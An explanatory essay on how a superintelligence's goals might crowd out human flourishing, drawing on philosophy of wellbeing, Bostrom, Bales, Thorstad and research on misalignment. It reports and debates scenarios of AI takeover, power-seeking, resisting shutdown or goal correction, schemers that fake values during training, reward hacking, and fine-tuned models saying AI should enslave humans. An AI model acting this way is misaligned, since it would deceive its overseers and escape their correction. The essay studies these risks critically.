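# Ways a superintelligence's goals could crowd out human flourishing

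## What would count as crowding out human flourishing?

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task, from scientific research to persuasion and long-term planning. Philosophers and AI researchers have long argued over what would happen to people if someone built one whose goals did not properly take them into account. In the scenarios they discuss, people might die, survive without the means to live well, or live comfortably while machines make every important decision about the future. Whether all of these outcomes are losses, and how serious they are, depends partly on what human flourishing is, which philosophers disagree about.

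No superintelligence exists as of late 2026. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and described humans as still central to AI development. In an earlier post, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September 2026), the company gave March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher under human supervision.

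### Goals, and harm without malice

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. A farmer whose final goal is her family's security may have instrumental goals of growing a bigger harvest and getting more water for it. Suppose she sinks a deeper well and pumps so much through a dry summer that the water table drops and the shallow wells in a nearby village run dry. She has nothing against the villagers and may never have thought about them, but they lose their water because she gave it no weight when she made her plan.

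Cases like this are common because people share a physical world. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales draws on the sociologist Heinrich Popitz's point that whoever cultivates land or poisons a forest changes the conditions of life for others, sometimes for generations. Bales thinks the same would hold for a powerful AI.

Bales uses a thin sense of "goal-driven", in which a system selects actions because they promote some outcome. This requires no feelings. One objection, which draws on the philosopher John Haugeland, is that nothing really has goals unless it "gives a damn", and that this requires a body and a place in a social world. Bales accepts that the objection should shift our views somewhat, but he doubts that it is decisive, because engineers might one day build systems that do give a damn and because the thin sense may be enough for the worry anyway. The farmer's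 pump, for example, would have emptied the wells whatever she thought or felt.

Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI pursues and those its makers or humanity would want it to pursue. It need not look like a malfunction, because the system may pursue the wrong goal flawlessly. The makers and humanity may also want different things. For example, a system that faithfully served the would-be dictator who built it would pursue goals that almost nobody else wanted.

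Much of the worry rests on two claims, both open to dispute. The orthogonality thesis is that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, so intelligence alone would not make a machine care about people. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will find the same means useful, such as resources and survival. If both are right, a very capable machine might seek a village's water whatever its final goal, and might give no thought to the people who live there.

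### What a contented person can lose

Flourishing means living well overall. Philosophers more often write about wellbeing, which is what is ultimately good for a person rather than merely useful to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes this from other kinds of value with the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good *for* the painting. Similarly, a future full of beautiful and ingenious things could contain no wellbeing if none of them were good for anyone.

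Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three groups, which differ on what the woman in this example has lost. She runs a bakery, is learning Portuguese so she can talk to her grandchildren, and enjoys arguing with two old friends. Then a machine whose only task is her happiness starts putting a drug in her tea. From then on she sits by the window in steady delight, and no longer runs the bakery, studies Portuguese or sees her friends. The drug has no side effects and the supply never runs out.

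If hedonism is true, the woman may have lost nothing. Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's version, the simplest, the value of a pleasure depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. The woman is then better off if her delight outweighs the mixed pleasures of her old life. Critics find this hard to believe. They ask us to imagine choosing, before birth, between eighty years of rich human life and the life of an oyster that feels very faint pleasure for as long as we like. Bentham must say that at some length the oyster's life becomes the better choice. Some hedonists accept this, but John Stuart Mill wanted to avoid it, so he added that pleasures differ in quality and that reading Shakespeare is worth more than any amount of basic animal pleasure. A follower of Mill could say that the woman has swapped better pleasures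 for worse. Critics object that this is no longer hedonism, because if a pleasure is worth more for being noble, its value depends on something besides its pleasantness.

Desire theorists locate the good elsewhere, in getting what one wants. What counts is whether the thing happens, whatever the person feels about it. The woman wanted to talk to her grandchildren and she doesn't talk to them, so she has lost something even though she feels no lack. (Robert Nozick's experience machine, which supplies perfect illusions of a life one would love, has pushed many philosophers towards a view of this sort.)

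But a drug can change desires as well as moods. Suppose that after a month the woman wants only the next cup of tea. If only present desires count, her life is going well again. Adding up satisfied desires over her whole life doesn't help much, because a craving that she satisfies every morning adds to the total. Derek Parfit imagined an addictive drug that gives no pleasure but produces, each day, a strong desire for more of it, which the addict can always satisfy without difficulty. It is hard to see why anyone should want to start taking it. One solution is to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, and the woman presumably didn't want to spend hers in a chair. Another is to consider what a person would want if fully informed, since someone who has known only a monastery may choose to stay there without any idea of the alternatives.

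Even the informed version faces a difficult case that John Rawls made famous, in which a brilliant mathematician knows all her options and wants most to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers conclude that counting grass is the best life for her. If a machine could reliably turn people into contented, well-informed grass-counters, an informed-desire theorist would have trouble saying what was wrong with their lives afterwards.

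Objective list theorists don't have this problem. They hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for a person in a way that can't be reduced to pleasure or satisfied desire. The woman lost her friendships when she stopped seeing her friends, and no later change in what she wants will undo that loss. If the list includes autonomy, meaning living one's own life in an informed and reflective way, then being secretly dosed was also a loss in itself. The usual objection is that such lists are elitist, because they count things as good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Some theorists respond with a hybrid view, on which the benefit of friendship doesn't consist in pleasure or satisfied desire, but a person receives it only if she enjoys or wants the friendship. The woman enjoyed her friendships, so she is worse off without them on this view too.

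*Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being*, a chapter in a Routledge handbook, criticizes the threefold scheme for using the objective list as a catch-all and for leaving out theories that make wellbeing a relation between a person and her own life, such as endorsing it or being satisfied with it. One of the omitted theories holds that happiness must be authentic to count as wellbeing. On this theory, a wife who is happy only because she falsely believes that her husband adores her lacks wellbeing. The woman at the window, who doesn't know what is in her tea, seems to be in much the same position.

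We should worry about superintelligence even before philosophers settle which theory of wellbeing is right. The choice of theory hardly matters if a machine kills everyone, because that would end people's pleasures, defeat most of their desires and destroy their friendships. It matters a great deal for futures in which people survive and are content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of wellbeing also does not settle what anyone may do to anyone else. A hedonist can think the woman is better off than before and still condemn the machine for acting without her consent.

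### Losing the future

The usual term for losses on the scale of a species is "existential catastrophe", which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It means human extinction, or some other event that would "permanently and drastically destroy" the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life for desirable development (quoted in Bales). Because the destruction must be permanent, a century of misery followed by a full recovery would be appalling but would not be an existential catastrophe.

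Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) divides these catastrophes into four classes. He defines them in terms of technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation is close to the greatest productive power and control over nature that is feasible.

- Extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never gets there. An AI guardian that banned all further research, and enforced the ban for ever, would be one way for this to happen.
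- Flawed realisation: civilisation does reach maturity, but in a form that is dismally and irremediably bad. It might, for instance, consist of superb machinery with no conscious being left to benefit from it.
- Subsequent ruination: civilisation reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

The disagreement over wellbeing also arises in the third class. Suppose the machine with the tea gave everyone the drug and built a technologically mature civilisation to keep supplying it. An objective list theorist would call that a flawed realisation on a vast scale, while a follower of Bentham might call it a great success. The phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" also isn't limited to human beings, which leaves room for argument about a future in which human lives have dwindled but other minds, descended from our technology, are flourishing.

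The idea of existential catastrophe is also a poor guide to how individual people are living. Under permanent stagnation, most people might have pleasant homes, good friends and interesting work for as long as the species lasts. An AI system could also wreck the lives of millions without reducing humanity's long-run potential. To describe such cases, one has to ask which people can still do which things.

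### Losing power

Bales distinguishes three things that people could lose in an AI takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power from humanity.

Domination is illegitimate power over people, meaning the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not, without the standing to have that power. Some power over others is legitimate. An honourable basketball coach, for example, decides how the team trains and who plays where, but does so with the players' consent and for their good. On some accounts, the ability to control others illegitimately is already domination, even if no one uses it, and Bales thinks very powerful AI systems would plausibly have that ability. He focuses on cases where they use it.

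Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a good life for oneself, which includes getting food and shelter, forming relationships and finding something meaningful to do. A contented person can still be incapacitated. If a drug makes a woman happy but leaves her unable to do anything except sit at her window, it has incapacitated her, even if hedonists are right that her life is going well.

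Humanity as a whole is disenfranchised, in Bales's sense, when humans lose their influence over the course of civilisation. If one human tyrant ruled the world by whim, nearly everybody would be powerless, but humanity would not be disenfranchised, because a human would still direct civilisation's course.

Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement can each occur without the others. Imagine an AI system with modest aims that uses threats to make the staff of a few power stations keep it running. It dominates the staff, but they may still have good lives outside work, and a system with modest aims has little reason to care where civilisation is heading. A system that drained a region's rivers to cool its machinery would incapacitate the inhabitants, who could no longer farm or stay there. But nobody would be giving them orders, and human governments elsewhere would still decide the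 larger questions. Bales gives an example of disenfranchisement alone, in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and runs a flourishing society here, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. The AI systems need not control these people or deprive them of anything they need for a good life, but the people have no say in nearly everything that happens from then on.

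Bales leaves open whether that last case is bad, and he concedes that some would not call it disempowerment at all. He also does not assume that every loss of human power is bad, since a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from the end of democratic control. He does not consider the radical forms likely, because they depend on strong assumptions. The main one is that some AI systems will have broadly scoped goals, which extend over such long times and large scales that more resources always help.

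Writers on the subject describe five main routes to losses of these kinds, and none of them requires an AI that hates anyone.

- A superintelligence that was indifferent to people could take the land, energy or materials they live on, much as the farmer took the water.
- A system might pursue only part of what people value, perhaps because its makers trained it on a proxy goal, a measurable stand-in for what they really wanted, and the parts they left out could disappear.
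- An AI that did care about keeping people safe or happy could confine them, or manage their lives so closely that little freedom or purpose remained.
- Many AI systems in competition could replace people step by step in work, government and culture, a loss of influence without any seizure of power that goes by the name of gradual disempowerment.
- An AI with a defensible moral outlook could decide that other minds had a better claim to the resources, including digital minds, which are possible conscious or otherwise morally important minds that run on computers.

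## Why might a superintelligence's goals leave out human wellbeing?

A superintelligence would presumably understand human wellbeing better than people do. It could read nearly everything ever written about happiness and grief, and predict what would make a particular person's life go better. Many AI researchers think it could have this understanding without caring about human wellbeing, mainly because of the orthogonality thesis.

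### Intelligence and final goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. A superintelligence could, for example, care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating more and more decimal places of pi.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On that definition, his orthogonality thesis is fairly easy to accept. An art forger and an art restorer may know the same things about pigments and be equally good at planning a month's work, but these abilities don't determine which trade each follows. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent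 for long. Neither exception rules out a highly intelligent machine with no interest in people.

Some philosophers believe that there are moral truths and anyone who fully grasps one will be moved to act on it. If they are right, a superintelligence that fully grasped that hurting people is wrong would be reluctant to hurt them. David Hume would have disagreed, since he thought beliefs never move anyone to act without an accompanying desire. Hume's view supports Bostrom's case, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if moral beliefs do motivate, a machine might have some other desire strong enough to override them. It might also be excellent at planning but lack whatever faculty is needed to fully grasp morality.

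Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit to show that someone can plan well and still lack good sense. A man cares about his pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except for those that will happen on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thinks this man is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because the man could still be excellent at arranging his week so that all the agony fell on Tuesday.

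In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the case for danger uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that machines will surpass humanity concerns general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals and change them. The orthogonality thesis concerns only skill at reaching given goals. A machine with general intelligence could question whether counting sand was worth doing, and without that ability it might never become powerful enough to threaten anyone.

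Leonard Dung answers this kind of objection in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024). He argues that it rests on a misreading of the claim that intelligence and goals are independent. A machine could reason about ethics as well as any philosopher and remain unmoved by its conclusions. Defining moral judgement so that it always brings some motivation doesn't rescue the objection, because an unmoved machine would then not have made a moral judgement but may still be very good at everything else.

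Dung seems to be right about what is possible. A machine needs some standard to judge its goals by if it is to reflect on them, and a machine that counts sand may have no standard except how much sand it will count. But Müller and Cannon's point is a reason to doubt confident predictions, since people who reflect on their goals sometimes change them, and nobody knows what a reflective machine would do.

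### From possible minds to trained ones

Bostrom notes in a footnote that a superintelligence that counts grains of sand could be possible without being likely. He adds that the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a goal of one's choosing, including respecting people.

*Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics 1* partly closes the gap between the goals a superintelligence could have and those it would actually have. Starting from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no real computer could run, it argues that superintelligences with essentially arbitrary goals can exist both in that idealised form and as physical machines. It then argues that if humans can build human-level AI, they can give it an extremely broad range of goals, as they can any superintelligence they might build directly or indirectly. But these arguments only concern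 what engineers could do if they wanted to. Nobody is trying to build a superintelligence whose goal is to count sand, and companies put considerable effort into making their systems helpful and considerate.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson therefore distinguishes a practical version of the thesis, which concerns the AI systems that current methods are likely to produce. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, an essay written for a competition on AI risk, quotes him. Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence could care only about paperclips, just as some people with IQs of 180 have mastered philosophy and science and now care mostly about heroin. But he thinks it normally takes some effort to separate intelligence and goals that far. He also thinks anyone who accepts the practical version must give up the belief that education can morally improve people who don't already share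 the right values. Aaronson holds that belief, so he rejects the practical version.

His evidence comes from human beings, who start out with much the same social emotions for education to shape. Bostrom says that Hannah Arendt and Benny Hill, who seem so different to us, are close neighbours in the space of possible minds because their brains are nearly identical. A language model has no such brain, but it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Bostrom could not have had this in mind in 2012, when he wrote that simple goals would be easier to build into an AI than human-like values. It is unclear how much of our concern for one another comes across in the text.

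Making a superintelligence more human-like would not be wholly reassuring, because it might then want to torture people, which a paperclip maximiser has no interest in doing. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* illustrates this with made-up odds. Suppose a mind drawn at random has a 99% chance of causing extinction and a 1% chance of supporting human prosperity, while a mind trained on human data has a 90% chance of supporting human survival, a 9% chance of wiping us out and a 1% chance of making us suffer. The essay treats which is better as uncertain, and someone who thinks the suffering could be vast enough might well prefer the random mind.

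Pessimists have often relied on a counting argument. A system could have many different goals and still perform well in training, but only a few of those goals give human wellbeing its proper place, so training will probably produce one of the others. In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked a prominent version of this argument, which concludes that training would probably produce "schemers", systems that behave well in training so as to gain power later. They pointed out that a parallel argument would prove that neural networks can't learn anything. For any set of training examples, far more of the ways to fit them give nonsense on new examples than give the right answers, yet networks routinely get new examples right. We therefore can't infer much from the number of bad possibilities unless we also know which possibilities training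 favours.

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. He argued that training tends to favour simple solutions, so they should get more weight in the count than complicated ones. This weighting removes the absurd conclusion that networks never learn, because the nonsense solutions are mostly complicated. The worry about goals may remain, because many bad goals are simple. The reply is fair, but it gives up the counting argument's main attraction, which was largely that it seemed to need no knowledge of how training works. Making a prediction with Hubinger's version requires knowing which goals are simple for a neural network to represent, and researchers understand that poorly.

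A narrow target can still be a likely outcome if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but many such machines exist because engineers were aiming at flight. Similarly, whether a superintelligence's goals include human wellbeing depends a lot on how well AI developers can direct its goals.

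### Two ways to miss

Reward mis-specification occurs when developers reward something other than what they want. Developers often train an AI system by giving its behaviour a numerical score and adjusting the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Human values are hard to put into numbers, so the score usually measures a proxy goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes several cases in which a system pursued the proxy without achieving the real aim. One agent, rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In another case, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the top of the red brick. The system learned to stand the red brick on end and let go.

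The computer scientist Stuart Russell has imagined the same mistake on a larger scale, in which we ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It reads the medical literature in hours, identifies millions of promising compounds, and within weeks has given every living person tumours in order to test all the compounds. The system understands the goal and pursues it competently, but the instruction left out everything else that patients care about.

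Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is correct. Thorstad also describes a 2022 experiment in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a simple video game to open chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in the training levels, so an agent that pursued keys for their own sake would earn about the same reward as one that collected them only to open chests. When the researchers put the agent into levels with plenty of keys, it went on collecting keys and neglected the chests. It could still find its way around and pick things up, but it used those skills for something nobody had asked for. Thorstad mentions another agent that learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then kept chopping as fast as possible in new surroundings until the forest was gone.

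These are small, old systems in toy worlds, and Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about a superintelligence from them. He builds on an argument by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2023) that language models already understand morality well and so are much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would consider giving everybody tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave the obvious moral reasons. It also explained why hoarding keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake.

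Thorstad argues that an AI system can fail to share our values exactly without being dangerous. For example, a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. To be dangerous, a system would have to care far too little about what happened to people, or so much about something else that harm to people hardly mattered to it. He thinks no existing example of misgeneralisation comes close to that.

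A common argument is that an AI could know what people value without valuing it. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* compares the problem to *King Lear*. Lear promises his kingdom to the daughters who profess to love him most. Goneril and Regan tell him what he wants to hear and turn on him once they have his power, while Cordelia, who loves him, answers honestly and loses her share. The essay also imagines an AI whose makers want it to promote happiness but reward it for results that go along with smiles, so it comes to want smiles. When it later works out that its makers meant happiness, it has no reason to change, because changing would mean fewer smiles. Similarly, people know that sexual desire exists because it led to offspring, but they still use contraception.

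We would expect GPT-4o's refusal from a system that cared about patients, but also from one that had learned which answers its trainers reward, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-4o cares. Language models' understanding of requests does make some failures less likely, because a system that is trying to do what we ask can now work out that "cure cancer quickly" does not mean "at any cost". But developers still use scores to shape what the system tries to do in the first place, and those scores can be wrong, or right for the wrong reasons, however well the system understands English.

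### How much would a small error matter?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) contains the best-known argument that getting nearly everything right in training would not be enough. Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in reliable detail. He would welcome a galaxy full of beings unlike us, with pleasures we could not imagine. But he argues that wanting such a galaxy is itself one of our values, and that it won't come about unless something that shares this value works to create it.

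Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind with almost all of human value, but without our wish not to do the same thing over and over, might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Yudkowsky thinks most intelligent minds would want only as much variety as was useful. Someone who has just moved to a town and wants the best possible dinner has reason to try several restaurants. Once they are sure which is best, they have no reason to go anywhere else if the best dinner is all they want. People do go elsewhere, because evolution happened to give us a taste for novelty for its own sake.

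He gives two further cases. A mind might care about the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, without caring whether any discovery had been made or any friend helped. It would then live in something like Nozick's experience machine. Or it might care about real discoveries but not about conscious experience, and fill the universe with discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy. (Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether this last case is possible.)

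How bad these futures are depends partly on what wellbeing is. A follower of Bentham would see nothing wrong with replaying the best pleasure forever, provided it stayed as pleasant. Most other people will probably agree with Yudkowsky that something has gone badly wrong, at least in futures without any consciousness. But that alone doesn't show that any small error would be disastrous.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) argues that the step fails because Yudkowsky's examples remove one component of value completely, which tells us little about what happens when every component is slightly off. By the same reasoning, human faces would be fragile because a face without a nose no longer looks human. A child drawing from memory may forget the nose, and a person writing down human values from memory may forget boredom, but AI systems that learn faces from many photographs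 rarely make that kind of mistake. Grace also observes that people differ in their values, so "human values" cover a range rather than a single point. A future run by an AI whose values fell within that range might be no worse for you than one run by other people.

Critics of the face analogy reply that a face generator is built only to produce a typical face, whereas a superintelligence with a goal would search for the outcome that scored highest on that goal. That outcome might be unlike anything in its training, and a slight error in the goal could have its largest effects in such unfamiliar cases. The risk would be much lower if the system settled for a good result among familiar options than if it searched every possible arrangement of matter for the best one. Grace herself makes an exception for systems that only pretend to have the values their trainers want, since their real values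 could be almost anything.

A toy model helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1:

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

If a future's value is the product of several factors, it is 0 whenever any factor is 0, as in Yudkowsky's examples. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average for each factor is one half, but the average value of the future is only (½)⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others has a value of only 0.034, while one better than 99.9% of them has a value of about 0.48.

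The same formula lends some support to Grace. If all five factors are at 0.9, the value is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, a real loss but hardly a catastrophe. But with twenty factors at 0.9, the value drops to about 0.12. So small errors could be tolerable if human value has few parts and very damaging if it has many. And if the parts add up instead of multiplying, losing one of five equal parts leaves four fifths of the value. Yudkowsky's conclusion does not follow from the complexity of human values alone. The parts must also depend on one another in roughly this way, and the errors must be either very large or very numerous.

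Even a low score would not always mean that people were badly off, because Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value against the best future that humanity could feasibly achieve. They describe a world of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like, and argue that it might still miss most of the achievable value, for instance because its people never settled beyond our solar system. For human flourishing, the errors that matter are those that would harm people, and these may be considerably fewer than the errors that would fall short of the best feasible future.

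### What experiments show about current models

Grace's comparison with faces suggests that training on human data will leave only small errors in an AI system's values. Researchers have begun to look for such errors in existing language models, though these models may not have values in any deep sense.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), gave models many pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500 and had them choose the one they preferred in each pair. They then looked for a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number. Such a function described the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices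 implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, which OpenAI surely did not intend.

Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell dispute what results of this kind mean in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They found that the preferences language models express can change a good deal with the format of the question. When they repeated the comparison of lives from different countries and let GPT-4o answer that it had no preference, it mostly did. A forced choice can make a very faint leaning look like a firm ranking, much as a person made to choose between two identical cups may usually take the one on the right. The consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found is real, but it may reflect how models answer one sort of question more than what they would do with power over actual people.

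More troubling evidence comes from experiments that change a model's training. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered requests for programming help with code that contained security holes, without mentioning them. None of the examples mentioned ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model a selected set of eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI systems should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions. The version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports a rate of about 50% for a newer model, GPT-4.1.

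In a control experiment, the researchers trained another copy of the model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That copy did not become broadly misaligned. So the original model seems to have learned something more general than a habit of writing bad code, perhaps the character of an assistant willing to harm the people it works for.

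Errors in training may not stay small. In this experiment, a fault in a narrow part of the data affected the model's answers about the future of humanity. But the researchers introduced the fault deliberately, and the altered GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers most of the time. The experiment therefore shows how errors can spread, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces such errors.

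Later work suggests that training favours this spread. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues trained models on bad advice, such as harmful medical advice, and tried to confine the bad behaviour to that subject. They succeeded only by adding a penalty for changes in the model's behaviour elsewhere. Without the penalty, the models became generally misaligned, which was a more stable and efficient way of fitting the data. Generalisation can also undo misalignment. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI report in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training models misaligned in this way on a few hundred harmless examples removed most of the bad behaviour.

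## Would such an AI seek enough power to displace people?

A superintelligence with the wrong goals might still do no harm. If it wanted only to calculate digits of pi, it could in principle do so with the computers it already had. People who expect trouble think it would soon want more computers and want to keep the existing ones from being switched off. They base this on instrumental convergence, the idea that resources and self-preservation are useful for most goals. Their critics mostly accept that power is useful, but doubt that an AI would pursue it at humanity's expense.

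### The same means to many ends

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that, without special precautions, a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and gather resources with no regard for anyone's safety. It would do these things without being programmed to, because being turned off would stop it from winning games and more computing power would help it win more of them. Omohundro expected almost any sufficiently advanced goal-seeking system to have such tendencies unless its designers counteracted them.

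Bostrom argued more generally that many intelligent agents would probably pursue survival, the preservation of their current final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources, because each would help an agent with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Preserving one's goals is the least obvious item. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to stop engineers from changing its goal to making as few as possible, because the change would lead to fewer paperclips. So a system with a faulty goal would have a reason to resist repair.

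Later writers often group the whole list under power. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who has put the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at over 10%, says power is useful for accomplishing objectives almost by definition. That is hard to deny, but we can't infer from it what an agent would be willing to do to get power.

### A choice with four endings

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and enter one of three rooms, where it will remain. We don't know what it wants, so we assign each of the four endings a random reward from the same distribution. Each ending is then equally likely to be the best, so staying on is best three times in four. With a thousand rooms, staying on would be best about 99.9% of the time. This is true even if the agent has no fear of death, because shutting down is only one of the many possible endings.

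Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a much more general result of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used Markov decision processes, which model an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns as much reward as possible. Their central theorem is about agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future, so that only where they end up matters. If relabelling the states would turn one set of endings into part of a larger set, then for most reward functions an optimal agent will tend to end up in the larger set.

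"Most" has an unusual meaning here, based on all the ways of shuffling a reward function's rewards among the states. If the rewards in the example are 10, 7, 4 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four endings. Six of these put the 10 on shutdown and eighteen put it on one of the rooms. By the theorem, at least as many arrangements favour the larger set as the smaller one, whichever rewards we start with.

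Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down averages 1/2 because only one outcome is left, while an agent that can still pick the best of three rooms averages 3/4. They also apply their result to the video game Pac-Man with its scoring removed. Dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings possible, so under most reward functions it is better to avoid the ghosts.

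The more powerful position is not always the better choice. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a counterexample in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, but the first action is optimal with probability only 1/3. Numbers like these could arise if a long corridor led to three rooms and a short cut led to two of them. An even slightly impatient agent would take the short cut unless the third room was its favourite, which would happen one time in three.

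The theorem is weaker evidence about trained systems. Turner and colleagues point out that learned behaviour is rarely optimal in complicated environments and that real agents, unlike those in their model, usually can't see the whole state of the world. They also note that designers try to choose good rewards, whereas their proof counts all the shuffled versions of a reward function equally. They conjecture, but have not proved, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower other agents.

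Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to extend the theory to trained agents in *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023). They considered all the goals that fit an agent's training rewards and assumed that the agent had learned one of them. Under some simplifying assumptions, they proved that the agent would probably avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation. But this is another counting argument, with the weakness that Belrose and Pope pointed out.

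### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad thinks that arguments from instrumental convergence conflate three claims. The first, Goal Realization, is that certain things, such as power, would help agents with a wide range of goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents would likely pursue those things. The third, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that they would likely pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Only the third would justify alarm, and Thorstad argues that its defenders have mostly supported the first.

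Thorstad uses himself as an example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. So Goal Realization can be true of an agent without Goal Pursuit being true in any drastic form. Thorstad does pursue money in the sense that he hopes to receive his salary every month, but he has no wish to rule the world, and most people would not want to either, even if they thought they would succeed.

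Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne observe that a state can seek power without destroying every competitor, partly because it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. An AI might likewise want power, but not strongly enough to seek human extinction.

Thorstad thinks that Turner and colleagues' theorem, which was meant to supply a firmer argument, supports the wrong claim. An AI's resistance to shutdown would explain why we could not easily stop it if it were already trying to disempower humanity, but wouldn't show that it would try. Power in the theorem's sense is also just a good position from which to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too.

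He then asks us to replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move among but never leave. In one of them, it might count sheep. If we add a Dreamland with ten states to the earlier example, ten of the thirteen endings are in Dreamland. The counting that favoured staying on now favours entering Dreamland. If that prediction is right, we can make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. If it's wrong, because a clever agent would see that the ten states are much the same, then the number of states was a poor guide to what the agent would do.

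A defender of the theorem could reply that most goals we would give an AI concern the outside world. A system that wants paperclips cares how many paperclips there are, and doesn't care which sheep it is counting. I think this is a good reply, but it assumes something about what the agent wants, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need no such assumption.

Thorstad's other objection is to the shuffling of rewards. Suppose he can either help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the numbers produces someone who thinks robbery is mildly good and helping is terrible. But Thorstad was not merely lucky to avoid being that person, and listing many more crimes he could have committed against her would not change that. Similarly, he thinks a superintelligence with a reasonable capacity for moral learning would not come close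 to having most of the shuffled values.

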